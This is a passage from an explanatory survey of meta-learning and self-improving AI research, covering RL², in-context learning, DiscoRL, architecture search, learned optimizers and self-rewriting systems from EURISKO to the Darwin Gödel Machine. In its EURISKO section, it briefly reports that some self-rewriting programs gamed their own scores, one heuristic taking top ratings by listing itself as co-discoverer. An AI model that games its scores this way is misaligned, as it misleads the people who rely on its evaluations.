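| 50 slot machines, 10 pulls | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 slot machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random decision problems, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random decision problems, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did better than the human-designed methods when time was short and worse when it was long. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the best human-designed method for the slot-machine problem, and the copy did as well as the original. The network could therefore represent a better learning procedure than the one TRPO had found. They concluded that the outer loop was the immediate bottleneck.

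They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes in each maze. On new mazes of the same size, its average path fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, so it was using what it had learned in the first. With more episodes in the same maze, its average path lengthened slightly and settled at 43 to 44 steps. The network's ability to navigate transferred to larger mazes better than its ability to learn from experience. It still reached the target about 96% of the time, but its second path was as short as its first or shorter in only 71% of the larger mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones.

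### In-context learning in language models

Large language models can also learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. The early models were trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. In 2020 OpenAI reported that one of them, GPT-3, could often do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt. This ability probably arises because text is full of lists, tables and translations in which a reader who picks up the pattern can predict what comes next. Pretraining then acts as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner one.

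Part of this process can be equivalent to a familiar algorithm. Suppose the prompt contains two examples, in which x = 1 gives y = 2 and x = 2 gives y = 4, and the task is to fit y = wx. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gives

w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer compare different parts of its input, can produce the same prediction without ever calculating w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives 3 and 6, and uses the results to weight the earlier answers:

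0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

Each additional layer can perform another step, which brings the prediction closer to the correct answer of 6.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proved this equivalence for a simplified attention layer in 2022, and found that small transformers trained on such problems learned much the same solution. That year, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on random linear functions, and the transformers then predicted new functions about as well as least squares, the optimal method for that problem. In 2023, Deqing Fu and colleagues found that successive layers approached the answer faster than gradient descent would, at a rate more like that of Newton's method, which also uses curvature.

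These researchers had trained their transformers specifically to learn functions from examples. In full-size language models, the resemblance to gradient descent is weaker. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues stressed in 2023 that a gradient step on a set of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. A learner starting from nothing could not learn a task from random labels, so the examples must mostly have helped the models recognize a kind of task they already knew.

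In-context learning seems to combine recognizing known tasks with learning new ones. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the example labels, so that positive reviews counted as negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, but large ones could follow it, so the share of learning seems to grow with model size.

In-context learning handles a far wider range of tasks than MAML or RL² could. But a model with fixed weights loses what it learned in context when the prompt is gone, and pretraining does not use it. In-context learning can still help with the outer loop indirectly, for instance when a programming agent reads the logs of earlier training runs and suggests a change to the next one.

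### Discovered reinforcement-learning rules

Unlike a learning procedure inside a network's activations, which belongs to that network, a separate update rule can train any number of new agents. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a learned rule that determined both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Researchers at Google DeepMind then scaled up this approach to create DiscoRL, which they describe in *disco rl*, the project page for an article in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

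In most reinforcement-learning algorithms, people decide what the agent predicts, usually its future reward, and write a formula for correcting its mistakes. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces the formula.

1. An agent produces probabilities for its possible actions, along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
2. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It returns targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards.
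3. The agent's parameters change to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. A program measures how much reward the updated agent earns and calculates how a small change in the meta-network would have increased it. It combines the results from a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusts the meta-network.

With θ for an agent's parameters and η (eta) for those of the meta-network, the two loops are

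θ ← θ − α ∇θ D(f, T)

η ← η + β ∇η Σ J(θ)

where f stands for the agent's outputs, T for the targets that the meta-network sets, D for the distance between them, and J for the reward that each updated agent earns. The form is the same as MAML's, except that the outer loop adjusts the rule instead of the starting point.

The meta-network began with random parameters, so its first targets were useless. As it improved, the extra predictions acquired meanings that nobody had specified. Some anticipated large rewards, and others how undecided the agent would be in its later choices.

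The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it on the same games reached an average score of 13.86, where 1 is a human player's score and the average excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this was better than earlier human-designed rules. The rule also worked on two collections of games not used to discover it, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training set produced a stronger rule, Disco103, which the researchers tested on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that, on these benchmarks as a whole, DiscoRL either beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them.

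Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a smaller experiment with the same method. Discovering Disco57 took about 34.2 billion steps of play, as many as 171 ordinary training runs of 200 million steps each. If a discovered rule halved the length of such runs, it would take 342 runs to save as many steps as the discovery used. A large laboratory could do that many runs, and everyone else can use Disco103 without repeating the discovery because DeepMind has released it.

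### How far the discovered rules transfer

Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed algorithm that DeepMind had published a decade earlier. The agents were small networks that trained for 4 million steps. In the Atari games, they read the console's memory instead of the screen.

| Average score | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
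| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 won only two of the six comparisons, although its discovery had included Atari games. On Breakout it was hardly better than a rule with random parameters. The conditions were unfavourable to Disco103, since its original evaluation used image inputs, much larger networks, and 200 million steps. Gaspard also used a single step size for all the learned rules, which may not have suited these agents. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, but suggests that a rule can transfer to a new game more easily than to a new kind of agent or a much shorter run.

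Training Gaspard's own rule took about 616 GPU-hours on 16 artificial games, each a neural network with random parameters. On four similar games not used in training, agents using the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On all six games in the table, they did better than agents using the untrained rule but never matched DQN. The rule's results were also erratic. Three of its five Space Invaders agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

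A different kind of change is to add a partner that is also learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103, which had been discovered using only single agents, to train teams. In a short navigation task, training raised the team's score by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before any training, so the agent had not become better by itself. In runs eight times as long, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm for teams, and kept its advantage with unfamiliar partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with its usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. A rule's value outside its original setting can thus depend on how long it runs and how researchers measure success.

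### Could a learned rule improve the outer loop?

DiscoRL improves the learning rule but not the process that discovers it. The discovered rule trains agents to choose actions, while the outer loop adjusts the meta-network by calculating gradients through the agents' updates. These are different problems, so a better rule for playing games does not improve the gradient calculations. To use the discovered rule to improve the discovery process, researchers would need an outer loop that solves the same kind of problem as the inner one.

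RL² comes close because its outer loop is itself a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which Duan and colleagues found limited its performance. Researchers could run a matched-improver test by training RL² networks with TRPO and with Disco103. If Disco103 produced the better learner, a machine-discovered rule would have improved an outer loop. For the loop to continue, the new learner would also have to help discover a better successor to Disco103, and its training on mazes or slot machines doesn't prepare it for that.

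People still choose the outer loop, and they have little evidence about which kind works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between the available approaches.

Language models offer another way to revise the search, because they can read the results of earlier searches. In *DiscoGen* (2026), an agent develops reinforcement-learning algorithms by editing code, and an automated system improves the agent's instructions. One resulting prompt tells the agent to seek balanced gains on two training games, Breakout and Freeway, because sacrificing one had led to worse results on other games. It also warns about learning rates that are too high. These are lessons about how to search, so the system has changed the improver as well as the algorithms. The same prompt includes a score from Asterix, a game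 outside the training set, so a fair test of its advice would have to use games that did not influence the prompt.

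## Automated search for architectures and optimizers

Almost every kind of deep learning depends on the network's architecture and its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. People usually design both by hand, but researchers have also written programs that search for better ones. A better design saves computing power in every later training run that uses it. A search speeds up AI development only if it saves more computing power than it uses and finds designs that people would not soon have found themselves.

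### Zoph and Le's controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small recurrent network, called the controller, to design other networks. Its search for image classifiers repeated four steps.

1. The controller writes a description of a network as a list of choices. For each layer, it chooses the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image) and which earlier layers feed into it.
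2. A program builds the network and trains it from scratch on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images after each of the last five passes through the training data. The reward R is the best of these accuracies, cubed.
4. A fixed rule makes the controller's choices more probable if R is above b, a running average of earlier results, and less probable if it is below.

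If aₜ is choice number t and P is the probability that the controller gave it, the rule moves the controller's parameters in this direction:

(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

This resembles the group-average rule for language models, except that each attempt requires training a whole network. Cubing the accuracy enlarges small differences between good networks. Accuracies of 0.94 and 0.95 give rewards of 0.8306 and 0.8574, so a difference of 0.01 in accuracy becomes about 0.027 in reward.

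The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that the search took two weeks. That is 11,200 GPU-days, or about 21 GPU-hours per network.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of test images. DenseNet, a similar network designed by people, misclassified 3.74% and ran slightly slower, but another version of DenseNet misclassified only 3.46%. Zoph and Le also designed part of their network themselves. They decided where to put the layers that shrink the image, and after the search they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

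In "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning", Zoph and Le also ran a separate search for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network repeats at every step. The new cell predicted English text better than the LSTM, the standard cell at the time, and they added it to Google's TensorFlow software. The controller, the network that proposed designs, learned to propose better ones during a search, but its discoveries never became part of it. It was itself an LSTM, so they could have rebuilt it from the new cell and tested whether it searched better, but they do not report trying this.

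### How weight sharing cut the cost

Nearly all the computing power went into training thousands of networks, measuring their accuracy and discarding their weights. In 2018 a method called ENAS avoided this by training one large network that contains every candidate. If two candidates both have a 3 × 3 filter at the same place, they use the same weights for it. The controller can then test a candidate by switching on the relevant parts of the large network, without training it separately.

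Another method from 2018, DARTS, dispenses with the controller. At each connection it runs all the possible operations oᵢ at once and mixes their outputs:

output = Σᵢ pᵢ oᵢ(x), where pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The numbers aᵢ can change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on training data and adjusting the aᵢ to reduce the error on separate validation data. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest shares. If a filter has a share of 0.6 at some connection and a plain copy of the input has 0.4, the final network uses the filter.

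*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the first searches took thousands of GPU-days, while a search with weight sharing takes about as much computation as fully training one network. Weight sharing makes the scores less reliable, because a candidate may perform better or worse with shared weights than with its own. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found in 2020 that sharing could change the ranking of candidates so much that it no longer reflected their true quality.

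### Random search in the same space

Zoph and Le had found that their controller did better than random search. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fairer test. Their version drew architectures at random, trained them briefly, and kept training only the promising ones. With about as much compute as DARTS used, it reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. On a standard text-prediction test, where lower scores are better, it scored 56.4 and ENAS scored 56.3. DARTS still did better than this method, but when Li and Talwalkar combined random search with weight sharing, they got the best result yet from any architecture search on the text test.

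Random search did so well because of the search space, the set of architectures that a search can produce. By then, most searches looked only for a small cell built from operations that already worked, and researchers stacked copies of the cell in a layout they had chosen themselves. Almost any network in such a space is good. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods with random architectures drawn from each method's own space, and many of the methods barely beat the random average. Training tricks, such as extra ways of varying the images, affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture. Yu and colleagues also found that, on average, the leading methods did about as well as random choice.

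Suppose an older network scores 96% with an old training recipe. A network found by search scores 97.3% with a new recipe, and random networks from the same search space average 97.0% with that new recipe. A paper could report a gain of 1.3 points, but only 0.3 points came from the search. The other 1.0 point came from the people who designed the search space and the new recipe.

Results from a single search are also unreliable. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods and found that none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best network found, apparently from one run.

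These controls show that a more sophisticated searcher added little in these search spaces. They do not show that automation was useless, because random search is also automated. Even if a more sophisticated searcher could improve itself, it would have little left to gain until somebody gave it a richer space.

Some designs found by automated search came into wide use. Google's researchers built EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image classifiers, by using search to find a small network and then enlarging it with their own scaling rule. MobileNetV3, a network for phones, combined automated search with changes made by hand. A 2017 search for activation functions, the simple non-linear functions that networks apply between layers, selected Swish, although other researchers had already proposed nearly the same function. Many large language models now use Swish within a component called SwiGLU.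 A 2021 search for improvements to the transformer, which people had designed, produced another activation function, squared ReLU, which NVIDIA used in its Nemotron-4 models.

### From LSTMs to VeLO

The simplest optimizer is gradient descent, θ ← θ − αg, where g is the gradient. Adam, a human-designed rule from 2014, also keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give every parameter its own step size. A variant called AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step, became standard for language models. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network U, which has its own parameters φ:

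θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − U(gₜ, …; φ)

In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM as U. They applied the same LSTM to every parameter separately, so it could train networks of any size. In the outer loop, the LSTM trained a network for some number of steps, and gradient descent then changed φ to reduce the network's losses over those steps. The LSTM beat human-designed optimizers on problems like those it was trained on. But *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) points out that it failed on networks with a different activation function.

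Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome this in *VeLO* by training their optimizer on a far larger variety of tasks. The optimizer has two levels. For each layer's array of weights, an LSTM takes in summaries of the gradients, the current loss and how much of the training run is left. It then sets the weights of a tiny network, which calculates the change to each parameter.

To train VeLO, the researchers made small random changes to φ, used the altered optimizers to train whole networks, and moved φ towards the changes that led to lower final losses. This took about 4,000 TPU-months over roughly four weeks. VeLO learned to take small steps, then larger ones, then small ones again, a schedule that people usually program by hand.

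On 83 test tasks, VeLO trained networks faster than Adam, even after the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate (α above) for each task. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat a human-designed optimizer with 1,000 settings to choose from on more than 85% of the tasks. But each task was small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned human-designed optimizer, even though the VeLO run processed four times as much data per step.

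### The 2023 re-test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from an independent benchmark: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images and predicting molecular properties. It compared VeLO with five human-designed optimizers at default settings.

Adam reached the target for training loss or accuracy on all four tasks within the time limit. VeLO reached it on only one, taking 13,215 seconds to Adam's 9,277. VeLO did better on validation data, which the networks had not trained on. It reached three of the four targets there, while the best human-designed optimizer reached two and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly luck. VeLO takes longer per step, so it completed fewer steps in the time allowed, and on some of these tasks more training makes a network worse on new data.

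They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user must tell VeLO how many steps the run will take, and the number given can determine whether VeLO reaches a target. On the advertising task, VeLO reached the training target only when they gave it a number 25% too low, but on the molecule task it did so only with the correct number.

VeLO's large speed advantage disappeared on these four tasks, which were larger than most of those it was trained on. Four tasks are a small sample, but the VeLO paper's own tests of large models support the same conclusion. VeLO was probably much faster on small tasks like those it was trained on, but companies spend most of their computing power on large ones.

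### How many runs repay the search

If training an optimizer costs S chip-hours and each later run saves s chip-hours, it takes n runs to break even:

n = S / s

Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.92 million chip-hours. If a small network reaches a given loss in one hour with VeLO and four hours with Adam, each run saves three hours, so VeLO has to train about 973,000 such networks to save as much compute as its own training used. This estimate ignores VeLO's extra computation per step and differences between chips.

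| What one hour of VeLO replaces | Chip-hours saved per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen four-hour Adam runs with different learning rates | 59 | 49,000 |
| One four-hour Adam run | 3 | 973,000 |
| One Adam run of 1 hour 6 minutes | 0.1 | 29 million |
| One Adam run of an hour or less | 0 or negative | never |

The first row shows that avoiding the search for a good learning rate could matter more than faster training. A million runs is plausible, since the VeLO paper trained over a million models just to compare optimizers. But if the speed advantage falls to 10%, as it might on unfamiliar tasks, the investment looks very poor.

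A learned optimizer could recover the compute spent training it much sooner if it were used on large models. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that training VeLO took about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. An optimizer that took that much compute to train and saved 10% of each GPT-3-sized run would recover it after 100 runs, but VeLO saves no compute on models that large.

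Newer methods need very little compute for the search. Training Celo took 24 GPU-hours (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, *Celo*, 2025), and training Celo2 took 4.5. Celo2 would make up for its training compute by saving 10% on a single run of 45 GPU-hours, although these figures leave out the researchers' time and their experiments with other designs.

Celo2 learned only from training very small networks that classified 8 × 8 pixel images, yet it trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and did better than AdamW. Unlike VeLO, it learns only the direction in which to change the parameters, so the user has to tune the step size. The VeLO paper predicted that the compute needed to train such optimizers would fall as it had in architecture search. It fell faster, by a factor of roughly 650,000 in chip-hours.

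### AutoML-Zero and Lion

A learned optimizer is a network that is hard to interpret. Other methods search for a short program instead, which people can read, simplify and run with little compute.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described in 2020, gave the search as little human knowledge as possible. It started from empty programs and used only basic mathematical operations to evolve three functions, which set up a model, made predictions and learned from examples. Each round copied a good program, changed it at random and removed an old one. The search rediscovered gradient descent and simple neural networks, along with known refinements such as averaging the weights over time. Random search, which had done well with cells, was far worse than evolution here because hardly any of the possible programs learn. The evolved algorithms worked on small problems and offered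 little that people had not already invented.

Lion came from a 2023 search by Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google, who started from AdamW instead of an empty program. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, around a fortieth of VeLO's chip-hours, and the researchers then removed unnecessary steps by hand. Leaving out weight decay, the resulting rule is:

θ ← θ − α · sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

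Here m is a running average of the gradients, and β₁ and β₂ set how much weight past gradients get. Because Lion uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, a parameter whose average is 5 moves as far as one whose average is 0.001. Lion also uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for pretraining some image models up to fivefold, with smaller gains on language models. They also said that Google had used it to train a system for search advertising. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found similarities between Lion's updates and those of learned optimizers, so two different kinds of search may have arrived at related rules.

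Evolutionary search changes programs at random, so most of its computation goes to bad ones. Newer systems such as AlphaEvolve have a language model propose the changes, which lets the search draw on what people have written about the problem.

### Muon and equal tuning

Keller Jordan and colleagues designed Muon, the most successful recent challenger to AdamW, by hand and introduced it in 2024. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and Muon treats the running average of their gradients as a matrix too. It then makes that matrix approximately orthogonal, which gives all its directions about the same strength. If the average gradient is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, the update is still about equally large in both. AdamW doesn't take these directions into account because it handles each weight separately.

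According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon has trained models with billions of parameters at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency, and developers used it for the Kimi K2 models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other large models trained with Muon.

Careful comparisons find smaller gains. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned each of about ten optimizers thoroughly and found that Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The fastest optimizers all worked with whole matrices, so Lion was not among them. The study also found that tuning the learning rate in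 a widely used AdamW recipe could nearly double training speed for a small model, so comparing a new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW can greatly overstate the improvement.

The ranking also depends on what researchers hold equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, a benchmark from October 2026, started AdamW and Muon from identical networks. Muon won every comparison when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. When both had the same training time, Muon won on images but lost to AdamW on language because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to bad settings. When the researchers picked one setting at random, Muon's expected shortfall from its best result was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

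People have kept improving Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a version that holds the norm of the weight matrices fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, it trained 20–30% faster than AdamW, and the advantage grew in longer runs.

Learned optimizers now perform almost as well as Muon, partly by copying it. Celo2 calculates an update with a small network and then applies Muon's orthogonalization to the result. One version differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes this learned update instead of a plain running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this version finished with a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned part of the optimizer made almost no difference at that size.

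Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved the performance of the same design with a better training procedure, ELO. The learned optimizer first imitates Muon, a human-designed optimizer, and then gradually switches to reducing the loss by its own methods. ELO also restarts many practice runs from a late stage, where learned optimizers tend to fail. The resulting optimizer beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion.

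For training large models, automated search has not yet clearly beaten the best human design, although it has come close using a few GPU-hours. This is weak support for Yudkowsky's expectation that a machine could quickly find many large improvements in design. People have not found many large improvements in optimizers either. Ten years after Adam, its best-known successor saved about a tenth of the training data in well-tuned comparisons at the billion-parameter scale. But most of the automated searches could only adjust numbers or recombine parts, so they are little evidence of what a system that understood the problem could find.

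### Optimizers that train optimizers

In most of this work, a human-designed optimizer such as Adam trains the learned one. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) replaced the human-designed optimizer with an already trained learned optimizer, which trained new ones from scratch. The paper compares this to using a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, to translate its own source code.

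Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed the human-designed optimizer altogether in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, one of machine learning's clearest examples of an improver applied to itself.

1. The researchers created ten learned optimizers with random parameters.
2. Each optimizer practised on a wide range of small training tasks, and an optimizer from the same group turned the results into changes to its parameters.
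3. About every three hours, a program compared two of the ten on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's parameters, together with the choice of optimizer that was training it.
4. The program sometimes assigned a different trainer at random, or changed how many steps of practice came before each update.

The run lasted ten days on 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers made hardly any progress or diverged, because the optimizers training them were just as poor. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with one learning rate for every task. Better optimizers were also better at training optimizers, so progress sped up. By the end, they outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each task, at least on the kinds of task used in training.

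The paper's graphs show that the speed of learning compounded. But starting from random parameters made the early stages very slow, so much of the later speed-up only made up for the slow start. A run with Adam as the trainer would have skipped those first days. Metz and colleagues do not report such a run on the same budget, so the experiment shows that the loop works but not that it beats a good fixed improver.

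A faster trainer also does not always produce a better final result. If learned optimizers trained one another four times as fast, a ten-day run would take two and a half days, but it might still end at the same level because people had fixed the optimizers' architecture, the practice tasks and the selection procedure. To keep accelerating, the loop would have to improve some of those too.

The VeLO paper reported that earlier self-trained optimizers had not been reliable enough to replace human-designed ones. It then tested how far self-training could go with a much stronger optimizer, using VeLO to train other learned optimizers.

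| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple optimizers for a single task | Usually matched or beat tuned Adam, but diverged in one case |
| A simple optimizer for several small tasks | Matched tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, for several small tasks | Diverged; with four times as much data per update, more stable but behind Adam |
| VeLO's own design, at full scale | Improved at first, then diverged |
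| An older, simpler design, at full scale | Kept improving and matched tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks, but did no better |

The full-scale attempt used about 4,000 machines. VeLO had become much better at training ordinary networks but not reliably better at training its own successor, and Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were out of reach for the time being. Training an optimizer was too different from the tasks VeLO was trained on, even though those included some learned optimizers. The gradients are also very noisy, and results improved with more data per update, which suggests that noise caused part of the problem.

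Huang and colleagues still used AdamW to train their optimizers in 2026. But each took less than seven GPU-hours to train, so a matched-improver test of AdamW against the best learned optimizer would now take little compute.

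## Programs that rewrite themselves

VeLO could train other optimizers but could not edit the program that trained them. A program with access to its own source code can change how it searches, what it stores and how it chooses its next change. Its progress compounds only if a version that does better at its tasks is also better at producing the next version. Researchers have tried to build such programs since the 1970s, and language models, which can write the code, have made them much more practical.

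### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after his earlier program AM had stopped producing new ideas. AM explored mathematics by following about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb that Lenat had written, such as looking at extreme cases. It started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at prime numbers. Its heuristics became less useful as it moved further from sets, and it could not write new ones.

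EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another. One heuristic looked for anything that was occasionally useful but usually wasted time, and proposed narrower versions of it. For example, if another heuristic helped only in geometry, it could write a version that ran only in geometry. It could also work on itself, which made EURISKO a self-applied improver.

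EURISKO's best-known success was in a 1981 national tournament of the space-combat game Traveller, in which players designed a fleet within a fixed budget. EURISKO simulated battles, and Lenat regularly went through the results and removed weak ideas. Its fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships won. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Other researchers could not check that estimate because he did not release the code.

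The new heuristics did not produce a growing number of better ones. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained part of the problem in 1984. AM's ideas were short programs in Lisp, which suited mathematics so well that a small change to a program often gave another meaningful idea. Heuristics were longer, and small changes usually broke them. Lenat designed a better notation for heuristics, which helped until EURISKO had found most of the good changes it could reach. He decided that programs needed far more general knowledge and started Cyc. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky judged that EURISKO's improvements had not led to enough further improvements, which in his later terms means that k was below 1. Some self-rewriting programs have also gamed their own scores, like the EURISKO heuristic that earned a top rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other heuristics' best ideas.

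### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter way to decide which changes to keep. His Gödel machine acts on its environment while searching for proofs about its own code. It begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its starting code and the goal it should maximize. It rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search for a better one.

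The machine can rewrite its own proof searcher. *Goedel Machines* contrasts this with an earlier method of finding programs, Levin's Universal Search, whose top-level procedure can never change.

Useful changes rarely come with proofs. To prove that a new prompt would help a coding agent, the machine would need axioms describing how the language model behaves and which bugs users will report. Even when a proof exists, finding it may take more computation than the rewrite saves. Ten years after the proposal, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had implemented it. It favored judging each change by its observed effect on performance, but acknowledged that this fails if the system's experience is too limited or misleading. Today's language-model systems also judge changes by their effects, usually by running the new version on a set of tasks.

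### STOP

A language model's harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory that make it an agent. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) was the first self-rewriting system to attract wide attention. Its harness, a short program, rewrites itself while the model inside it stays fixed.

1. The researchers write a seed improver. It asks the model for several better versions of a given program, scores them and returns the best.
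2. They give the seed improver its own source code as the program to improve. The score of an improver is the average quality of the solutions it produces on practice tasks.
3. The rewritten improver replaces the seed and rewrites itself in the next round.

In symbols, with L for the language model and û for the score, each round computes

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver I appears twice on the right, once as the program that does the work and once as the program it works on.

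The practice task was to find a hidden rule from examples with some wrong labels. With GPT-4, average performance on new examples rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the simple seed into programs that used established search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, the same loop made performance worse, probably because a weak model writes a slightly worse improver and then has to use it to write the next one. This difference between models resembles the threshold that Yudkowsky expected, although the evidence covers only three models and GPT-4's gains were modest.

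The researchers then compared an improved improver with the seed on five new kinds of task, giving both the same starting solutions. The improved version did better on all five. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the seed raised the score from 0% to 21.2% and the improved version raised it to 75.1%. In a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the seed raised the score from 20.4% to 20.6% and the improved version raised it to 22.1%. This is close to a matched-improver test, in which an old and a new improver start from the same system with the same budget. But the seed makes only one round of suggestions, while the improved version keeps searching, so its higher scores may come partly from making more calls to the model.

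These tasks also do not measure how well an improver rewrites improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a version of the improver can be better at ordinary problems without being better at optimizing itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which rewrites a complete coding agent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents its combination of tests and evolutionary search as a more feasible alternative to proof. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one, and repeats four steps.

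1. It picks a parent from the archive at random. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's code and past failures and writes an instruction about what to improve.
3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a few programming tasks, then more if it does well. If it still works, it joins the archive.

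The archive keeps agents that are not currently the best, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that later versions can use. Without an archive, a bad rewrite affects every later version.

Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its coding agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, with the language model unchanged. The rewrites included better tools for editing files and ways of handling long inputs. DGM did better than a version without the archive of earlier agents, and better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. The second comparison is between whole runs, so it cannot show that the late agents were better at rewriting.

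DGM's design assumes that agents better at programming will be better at reprogramming themselves. This is plausible because both are programming, but fixing a bug a user has described requires different skills from working out why an agent fails and what would improve it.

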